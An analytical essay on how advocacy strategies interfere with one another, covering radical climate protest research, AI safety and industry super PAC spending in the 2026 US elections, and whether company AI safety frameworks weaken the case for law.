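Berglund and colleagues found that concern about climate change stayed high throughout the campaign, although only 16% of people had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. In May 2023 more people supported than opposed the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences. By July more opposed it, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. The researchers think the Conservative government caused the temporary shift by promoting new licences as a matter of energy security. They doubt that Just Stop Oil was responsible, because only 17 of the 250 people in a small survey could describe its demand accurately.

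This argument is not entirely convincing, because Just Stop Oil's unpopularity could hurt a party that ministers had linked to it even if voters did not know what the group wanted. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, had called the Labour Party, which opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". But the damage, if there was any, did not last. Labour later won power and banned new licences, and Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, claiming that it had achieved its aim. Berglund and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether the parties would have taken the same positions without the group.

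The strongest evidence of harm concerns the law. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil when it gave the police and courts more power over protesters, and in July 2024 five of the group's activists received prison sentences of four to five years. A law against disruptive protest can also be used against other groups, so one group's tactics can make another's legally riskier even if public opinion does not change. However, police have mainly used the new laws against Just Stop Oil itself. The public also favoured restrictions before the group appeared. In February 2022, 63% supported plans to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. Just Stop Oil may have given the government a better justification for restrictions it already wanted.

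British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023, the group's small protests overshadowed a London march at least a hundred times larger. But only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Journalists also gave activists less space to explain themselves. Most articles in a sample from April 2022 quoted an activist, but by June 2023 the share had roughly halved.

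### German news and its readers

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from several years of coverage by eight German news outlets, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. The study used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, the moderate group known for its authorised demonstrations. It then tested whether those ratings changed after a month with many articles about Last Generation, the radical group.

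Among readers who commented, the effect depended on the outlet. The table shows how the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future changed for every ten more articles about either group in the previous 30 days.

| Comments at | After articles about Fridays for Future | After articles about Last Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | −10% | +7% |
| Right-leaning outlets | +4% | −5% |

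Last Generation's protests therefore seem to have helped the moderates among sympathetic readers and hurt them among hostile ones. The changes were small. About 88% of comments at right-leaning outlets were already unfavourable to Fridays for Future, so a 5% fall in the odds of any other kind of comment would reduce the share of those comments from 12% to about 11.5%.

News articles stayed about as favourable after coverage of Last Generation, but became less favourable after heavy coverage of Fridays for Future, perhaps because journalists had tired of it. This decline explains why the odds of a more favourable article were 20% higher after ten articles about Last Generation than after ten about Fridays for Future.

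Mayrhofer and colleagues call this a positive radical flank effect because they define the effect as the difference between the two kinds of coverage. That comparison is right if Last Generation took up news space that Fridays for Future would otherwise have had. If Last Generation's protests brought additional coverage, the relevant comparison is with no protest at all, and by that measure the moderates gained nothing in the articles.

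The short-term gains did not last. Over longer periods, the volume of Last Generation coverage had no distinct effect on news articles. At left-leaning outlets, the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 14% for every hundred articles about Fridays for Future but by only 7% for every hundred about Last Generation. Mayrhofer and colleagues define this as a negative flank effect, although support still rose. Comments at right-leaning outlets also became less favourable to Fridays for Future after Last Generation emerged. They do not count this one-off drop as a flank effect because the trend over time did not change, but if Last Generation caused it, Fridays for Future still lost support as a result.

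People who post comments under news articles are not typical voters, and some of the comments may have come from bots or organised campaigns. Hendrik Meyer, who led a separate study of German coverage, was more pessimistic about Last Generation. He told the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* that the group's actions seemed to have had "rather negative outcomes", possibly because blocking cars offended German drivers much as violence would offend people elsewhere. His study showed that media coverage of Last Generation concentrated on extremism and crime, but this is evidence about how journalists described the group, and his view of the consequences was his own judgement.

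### Why experiments and field studies disagree

Most of the studies that find harm are experiments, while studies of real groups more often find no effect or a positive one. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of study capture different stages of public reaction. Participants in an experiment usually read about an unfamiliar group and answer immediately, when they may be most annoyed. By contrast, 87% of British adults had already heard of Just Stop Oil by November 2022, and the M25 blockade followed a long series of protests.

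Experiments also remove differences in publicity. Ozden, one of the researchers behind the M25 survey, objects in the critique *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experiments show a peaceful march and a blockade to the same number of people, whereas a real blockade reaches a far larger audience. The extra publicity helps only if viewers react positively on average. Suppose a march reaches a million people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches ten million and wins over 1%. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade 100,000. But if the blockade puts off 1% of its audience, it loses 100,000 supporters, and less publicity would have been better. The French experiment suggests that this can happen, since people who read about extreme protests became less supportive of climate policy than people in the control group.

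Other features of the experiments could make radical groups look more helpful than they are. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that describing two groups in quick succession encourages people to compare them. With more time in between, people's impression of the radicals might instead have carried over to the moderates. The M25 survey had a similar weakness, since it asked about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth in the same questionnaire. The experiments also didn't include a government minister or a newspaper trying to persuade people that the moderates and the radicals were the same, as Shapps did with Labour.

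Some of the remaining differences between the studies arise because they measured different things. A protest can make the radical group less popular and a moderate group more popular without increasing public support for the policy that both want, so results that seem to conflict could all be correct. Radical tactics clearly tend to hurt the group that uses them. The evidence that they help moderate groups is weaker, and the evidence on whether they help the cause is divided. None of these studies measured how much a protest changed the chance that a law would pass, which is what someone choosing a strategy portfolio would most want to know.

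### Protest over AI

People who worry about advanced AI have a similar disagreement. Some advise officials, draft technical standards or take jobs at AI companies. They need officials and executives to see them as reasonable, and many fear that protesters will make the whole subject look extreme. Supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI systems, often expect a public demand for a pause to make audits and transparency rules look like a sensible compromise. Social Change Lab presented its M25 findings to effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, partly because it had noticed that many effective altruists were sceptical of radical tactics.

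The climate research gives PauseAI's side less support than it might seem to. The argument about compromise depends on PauseAI having a more radical *goal* than other groups, but in experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics increased support for moderate groups, while a radical goal had no clear effect. PauseAI holds demonstrations, which the researchers classed as a moderate tactic. If the results carry over to AI, PauseAI should neither make its more cautious allies much more appealing by comparison nor do them much harm.

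These findings may not carry over, though. The experiments measured what members of the public thought of activist groups, while the argument about compromise mainly concerns bargaining. A legislator who dislikes every form of AI regulation might accept a transparency law to prevent something stricter, whatever the public thinks of the people demanding it. Or a minister might stop inviting AI safety researchers to meetings after a protest that most voters never heard about. The civil rights donors are the closest parallel, since they were also a small group whose decisions directly affected moderate organisations.

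People also need to be able to tell the groups apart for the contrast to work. Social Change Lab cautioned that a positive flank effect may work best in a large movement with clearly separate factions. Climate campaigning has well-known, distinct organisations, but groups concerned about AI are newer, and some have confusingly similar names. The similar names became a problem for PauseAI and another protest group, StopAI, in April 2026.

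### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day. Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, had written about his opposition to AI companies, and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

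Journalists quickly turned their attention to the protest groups. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both organisations had condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. He had, however, joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he wrote the previous December that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI removed him from the forum after the attack.

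The suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July he appeared in court on local charges, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His diagnosis could make him eligible for a mental health programme instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking this in July.

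An attack like this one is a poor test of radical protest as a strategy, since no campaign group is known to have planned or endorsed it. It could still make success less likely for groups that share the suspect's reported fears about AI. A review of flank research by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised by the University of Hamburg, concluded that radical action is more likely to harm moderate groups when it involves violence. The Austrian experiment suggests that PauseAI and StopAI were right to condemn the attack. But it compared moderates who rejected radical actions with moderates who endorsed them, so it is less clear how much condemnation helps a group that nobody expected to approve.

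No study appears to have measured a radical flank effect in AI, so people choosing strategies in that field do not know whether protest helps or hurts their other work. Following the model of the M25 survey, researchers could question the same people before and after a planned protest, and ask half of them only about a moderate AI organisation, so that the questionnaire itself did not prompt a comparison with a radical one. The study would need at least 1,600 people for a comparison of the two halves to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. A survey of the public would still miss the officials and legislative staff on whom many AI safety groups depend, and there may be too few of them for a survey to detect such a small effect.

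## The 2026 US elections: AI safety money and the spending against it

Legislators can ignore a protest more easily than money that might pay for advertisements against them. In the 2026 US congressional elections, supporters of strict AI rules and supporters of light ones each spent tens of millions of dollars. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that AI safety spending could provoke so much opposition that politicians would avoid the subject, which would also hurt other attempts to pass AI laws. That would be interference through *backlash*, in which the opposition one strategy provokes also hurts others.

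### Two networks of donors

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million but claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

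Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

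By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by Gage's count, or $79 million according to a tracker Stan cites. Gage attributes $27.9 million to the industry side, which started first, and $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much, to Public First and other groups that wanted tougher rules.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The networks' biggest fight was over a June Democratic primary in Manhattan, in a district where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win the seat. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Even by that lower figure, spending for and against Bores made up 42% of what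 the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. With 94% of ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.0% of the vote and Bores had 35.0%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht put the spending at $19 million and in one passage implied that all of it had supported Bores. That figure is more than Public First spent but less than the two networks spent together. He may have included other groups that backed Bores, or used early filings. The published figures do support his claim that opponents can counter a campaign for less than it cost, since Leading the Future spent about 54 cents for every dollar Public First spent.

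It is much less clear that the attack ads beat Bores. If about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the race would have been tied, so the ads could have been decisive, but so could Lasher's endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Leicht himself calls Lasher the presumptive nominee from the start, which would mean the ads made little difference. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) describes a more open race, with four leading candidates in April.

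Leading the Future did not gain an opponent of regulation either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later told Sledge that the spending had helped raise AI as an issue.

### How spending could close other routes

Leicht wrote his essay when AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their employees rich. He expected some of them to give large sums to AI safety, and feared that the money would all go through a few similar organisations. His argument has five steps:

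1. A few organisations with similar funders and opinions spend heavily on a few races. Opponents can then treat "AI safety" as one thing and campaign against it.
2. Opponents spend in the same races. When one network endorses a candidate, the other wants that candidate to lose, both to keep an adversary out of Congress and to show that its own money works.
3. The opponents don't have to match the original spending, because a visible attempt to buy influence is easy to attack.
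4. The race becomes a fight about AI. Other candidates decide that it is safer to say nothing on the subject, and party leaders advise them to stay out of it.
5. Legislators with different ideas for AI law find it harder to recruit supporters, even if they never took money from either network.

If the process stopped at the third step, donors would waste their money but leave other strategies unharmed. The process harms those strategies by frightening legislators they depend on. Leicht believed this was already happening, but he named no legislators who had backed away.

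In 2024, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had made a broader argument about backlash. His *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, and tries to influence which values AI systems learn. Ngo argued that outsiders judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it, because they cannot check the community's motives and well-meaning people often do the same things as ambitious ones. He did not accuse the community's members of selfishness. He gave the movement for open-source AI and public criticism of billionaire philanthropy as examples of the resulting backlash.

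Ngo recommended work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also warned against overreacting, because avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself. A later commenter on his post was more pessimistic and argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties, however tactfully its advocates behave. If the commenter is right, some of the apparent reaction to safety money would have happened without it.

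### The dispute over the Trahan-Obernolte draft

Leicht's main example of one strategy obstructing another is the Great American AI Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in draft on 4 June 2026. It would have put versions of the strongest state rules for advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, the industry would have got *preemption*, where federal law overrides state law. The draft would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

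Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Leicht complained that the ads linked the ban to school shootings and ignored what the draft would do for safety. He thought other politicians would conclude that they too would face attack ads if they proposed an unusual compromise.

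The order of events complicates his account. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* shows that the group announced the campaign while Trahan was still preparing the bill. The group was therefore warning about preemption, not responding to a text that people had read. That may make the group look even less open to compromise, but it also explains why the ads did not discuss the draft's safety rules.

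Opposition also extended beyond safety groups. More than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, signed a letter against the bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Industry groups also objected. Leicht accepts that the draft would probably have failed anyway, so his complaint is mostly about its effect on later proposals.

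The interference here differed from that in the fight over Bores. Some of Trahan's critics wanted stronger AI rules and opposed the draft deliberately. By Leicht's own account, they expected better terms if they waited, and had built an alliance with unions and child safety groups that would never accept preemption. Their strategy of waiting for a better bill required them to block this one, and whether that was a mistake depends on how likely the better bill was.

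### Why some people prefer one large effort

According to Leicht, some supporters of Public First's approach think a divided movement would lose. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and they don't think a Democrat can win a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They therefore think donors should find the strategy that can win and put all their money into it.

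Leicht replies that each extra dollar soon achieves less. Donors can first use money to persuade politicians to care about AI safety, by developing a message that suits them and giving them enough support to stick to it. After that, more money mostly goes into trying to win elections, which is much harder. Leicht would rather win over a few politicians in every camp before spending millions on one contest. If he is right about diminishing returns, donors have a reason to spread their money even if it provokes no backlash.

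A second reply is that if only the AI industry spends, politicians may learn that supporting regulation ends careers. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost in Ohio in 2024, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of that industry's influence in Congress to legislators' fear of such spending. Leading the Future started before Public First and copied Fairshake's approach. If nobody had defended Bores, it could have presented his defeat as a warning to others.

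The reply and the argument it answers both assume that AI money frightens politicians, but they differ on whose money does. Withdrawing Public First's money would remove one side of an expensive fight but leave the threat from the industry. The effect on politicians could be good or bad, depending on whether they fear the publicity of a fight more than facing the industry alone.

### What happened in November

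Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But in an exit poll that Gage reports, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, because someone can care about data centres and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

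The prediction that politicians would avoid AI fit the campaign poorly. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Brown, who regained a Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto spending against him, said in his victory speech that he did not work for data centres. But a candidate can attack data centres without taking a position on safety tests for the most advanced AI models, and politicians may still have avoided that narrower subject.

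The industry's own money seems to have provoked the clearest backlash. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Sledge reported that observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

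Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after these defeats, and thought a strong AI law had become much more likely. It is tempting to read the results as a victory for Public First's money, but party explains them almost as well. These are the general election results for candidates whom Gage names as having the support of either network:

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
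|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, without knowing who had paid for the ads, would have been right for 12 of the 13. Two other groups that wanted tougher AI rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, saw all 11 of their targets defeated. That total counts one Republican senator twice, and nine of the ten people were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

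Win rates can mislead even in an ordinary year, because donors choose which races to spend on. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

To measure the effect of the money, researchers would need similar races without it. Suppose Democrats with Public First's support did eight points better than their party did in the same districts in 2024, while Democrats in similar districts without that support did seven points better. The money might have added one point rather than eight. Even this comparison would overstate the effect if Public First had picked unusually good candidates.

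Much of the damage that Leicht describes also does not show up in election results, such as when a legislator privately decides not to sponsor an AI bill. Researchers could look for it by interviewing legislative staff, or by checking whether members who saw a colleague attacked became less likely to sponsor AI bills than members who did not.

Trahan, at least, was not frightened off. She and Obernolte followed their draft with another bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 1 December she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to act. But she is one unusually committed legislator, so her persistence is weak evidence about people who were less sure.

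The elections also improved the prospects of those who had opposed her draft. Hashim predicted that early in 2027 Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower limits on state laws. If that happens, waiting will have worked, but partly because Democrats won by more than almost anyone had predicted. A narrow Republican victory could have made the June draft look like a missed opportunity.

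### When more messengers would help

Leicht proposes a "roster of uncorrelated bets", with many organisations that differ in their donors, politics and ideas about AI. He thinks a Republican candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one from the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might avoid any group with ties to an AI company. With more organisations, each politician could find one worth talking to, and opponents would have no single group to attack. Leicht also thinks open disagreement among safety advocates would make them look less like a coordinated influence campaign, which might ease the suspicion that Ngo described.

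But uncorrelated bets can still interfere with one another, so low correlation alone does not solve the problem he identifies. More messengers would reduce interference only if opponents, voters and legislators treated them as separate and none of them drove away people the others needed.

Giving groups separate names will not achieve much if their money comes from the same place. Public First already has Democratic and Republican arms, and in July its nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). An opponent can still call all of it Anthropic's money. Splitting one large donor network into ten would achieve little if Leading the Future responded to the combined total, just as capping the size of each hedge fund achieves little if they all buy the same shares.

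Even groups with separate donors can harm one another's reputations. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public outreach, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reported that clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Every new messenger adds some risk of a similar episode. In the Austrian climate experiment, moderates gained from a radical group only when they distanced themselves from it, so Leicht's organisations may need to be willing to criticise one another in public.

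Groups also need to avoid attacking one another's potential supporters, particularly in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56, in which case they would need four Republicans. Winning over one party is then not enough. Suppose that a bill has a 0.80 chance of getting the Democratic votes it needs and, independently, a 0.20 chance of getting the Republican ones. It passes with probability 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Two new groups could have very different effects:

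| New group | Chance with Democrats | Chance with Republicans | Bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A conservative group that annoys some Democrats | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A partisan group that attacks Republicans | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The conservative group is worth having despite the friction it causes, because it helps where the bill is weakest. The partisan group makes the bill less likely to pass, even though it pleases the larger party. Tomorrow Together took the partisan approach in October by spending $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Both senators lost. If the ads contributed to those defeats, they may have helped by changing who votes in the Senate, an effect the table leaves out. If the senators would have lost anyway, the ads may have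 mainly affected the Republicans who remain.

Guardrails Alliance, which says its goal is to make AI money politically toxic, threatens Leicht's plan more directly. If it succeeds, candidates may also refuse help from Public First, which depends heavily on Anthropic, and from the newly rich AI employees whose donations Leicht hopes to spread across the political spectrum.

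## Company safety frameworks: substitute for law or draft of it

Anthropic has funded campaigns for stricter AI laws and has also written rules for itself. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will use once its AI models reach certain dangerous capabilities. For instance, a company might promise to block requests related to biological weapons and protect a model from theft if the model could help a science graduate make such a weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

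People who want binding laws or a halt to AI development disagree about whether these frameworks help them. A framework might work as a first draft of a law by showing legislators what to require and that companies can comply. Or legislators might decide that the framework makes a law unnecessary. That would be *legitimization*, making an activity or actor look acceptable and so weakening strategies that oppose it.

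### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic defined the first sets in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined because it did not yet know what much more capable models would need.

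It has revised the policy eight times since, loosening some commitments and tightening others:

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and operate alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
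| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for models that could help states develop weapons |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Regular public risk reports and safety goals; outside review in some circumstances |
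| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Fewer employees are guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports | An independent trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand outside review; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Some of the early changes were minor. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and said the longer interval between evaluations would prevent rushed testing. That reason is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can move a limit it set for itself.

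The change in February 2026 was much larger, because Anthropic gave up its promise to meet the highest standards whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that passes its threshold for automated research. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic has to catch up with them. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

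In its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the public still had to rely largely on what Anthropic reported about itself. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In the new version, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers, among other things, AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors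 in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, but did not publish the forecasts behind the decision.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required it to hold back any model that crossed a threshold until the matching safeguards were ready. Under the current version, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and submit its risk reports to outside review. The stronger measures it recommends for the industry remain optional. Nevertheless, on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company acted cautiously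 under a looser policy, but the public could not have relied on that policy to make it do so.

### How a framework could make law less likely

The legitimization argument has four steps:

1. A company publishes a framework and says it will add safeguards as its models become more dangerous.
2. Officials, journalists and the public take this as a sign that the company has the danger under control, so continued development looks responsible.
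3. A law or a pause seems less urgent, and the people campaigning for one find it harder to recruit allies.
4. The law or pause becomes less likely, although the framework is weaker and the company can rewrite it.

Suppose a law has a 0.30 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and frameworks reduce that to 0.20 by making the law less likely to pass. Under the break-even rule from the first section, the frameworks are then worth having only if their own chance of preventing the catastrophe is above 0.125.

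The weakest step is the second, because a list of dangerous capabilities can alarm people as well as reassure them. Anthropic hoped it would cause alarm. When a model crossed a threshold, the company meant to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It now says that this mostly failed because its tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

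Some critics make a similar argument about safety researchers at AI companies. They point out that a company needs the tolerance of investors, customers, regulators and its own staff, all of whom judge safety mainly by appearances. They also believe that nobody can make very general AI systems safe as fast as companies are building them. If so, safety researchers improve the company's reputation much more than its products, and help it avoid restrictions that would have reduced the danger.

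People who disagree with this mostly think that safety research can work, because imperfect methods might control AI systems for long enough to get useful research out of them. Staff who monitor dangerous capabilities may also make a company look *less* safe, by finding problems early. The critics reply that a monitoring team is good marketing, because it makes the company's products seem extraordinarily powerful.

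Another reply is that a talented researcher who joins an existing safety team adds little to the company's reputation, because outsiders can see that the team exists but can rarely tell whether its work is good. The researcher may add more to actual safety. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to take a job. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole team, which could still reassure the public even if no individual member makes much difference.

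### Self-regulation to avoid regulation

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a general theory of pre-emptive self-regulation in 2000, with pollution in mind. In their model, companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes a lot of effort because they are numerous and hard to organise. Companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

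Suppose a law would give the public benefits worth 10, and a successful campaign for it would cost 4. Without voluntary action, people campaign for a net gain of 6. If companies offer safeguards worth 6.5, a law would add only 3.5, so nobody campaigns. The public gains 6.5 instead of 6, and companies avoid the law's stricter requirements. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett showed that pre-emption can benefit both sides in this way under certain conditions. They also found that American companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of regulation motivated them.

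The good result depends on the public knowing what the safeguards are worth. If people believe the value is 6.5 but it is really 2, they still don't campaign, and they end up 4 worse off than with the law. This mistake is easy to make with AI, since even Anthropic struggles to interpret its own tests. The good result also depends on companies keeping their promises. If they cut the safeguards from 6.5 to 3 once a law is no longer likely, a campaign becomes worthwhile again, but rebuilding it may take years.

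The theory predicts that voluntary safeguards will weaken when the threat of law recedes. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 partly fits this, because it cites an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons for the rewrite, along with the ambiguous tests and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. If political pressure does keep frameworks strong, then campaigning for a law improves the frameworks, even though the frameworks may make the law less likely.

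### The energy nudge and the carbon tax

Experiments on climate policy have found a similar asymmetry. David Hagmann and two colleagues tested whether a mild policy reduces support for a stronger one, a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild policy was a *nudge*, which steers people's choices without removing any options. In this case, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan that they were free to leave.

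In the first three experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, everyone decided on both policies, but some saw the tax first and others saw the nudge first.

| Participants | What varied | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
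|---|---|---|---|
| 201 Americans | Nudge available or not | 70% | 55% |
| 800 Americans, half of whom read more about the tax's costs | Nudge available or not | 72% (fewer costs), 46% (more costs) | 63% (fewer costs), 38% (more costs) |
| About 400 Americans | Nudge available or not | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 Americans | Order of the two policies | 61% | 43% |
| About 320 graduates of a public policy school | Order of the two policies | 76% | 59% |
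| About 380 Americans | Order of the two policies | 70% | 60% |

In the second and last rows, the differences are too small to rule out chance, but support fell every time. The effect averaged 0.30 standard deviations across the energy experiments, about twice what Simpson and colleagues found for radical protest. The public policy graduates are especially relevant because just over half of those in the study had held jobs connected to policymaking.

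The nudge seems to have made people feel that the problem was being dealt with. A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Hagmann told Carnegie Mellon University that many people appear to treat nudges as substitutes for a carbon tax, when the nudges were meant to complement it.

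In the last experiment, either of two added messages removed the effect. The researchers told one group that the nudge would have very little impact on emissions, because few people would switch plans and household electricity causes only a small part of the problem. Support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%. It rose to 73% in another group, who read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

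This suggests that a company could publish a framework without weakening the case for law, as long as it said prominently that the framework was not enough. Anthropic says this in its current policy, which lists the measures the whole industry needs and admits that the company cannot promise to follow them alone. But the participants in the experiment read the warning immediately before they decided, while a legislator may hear only that Anthropic has a safety policy.

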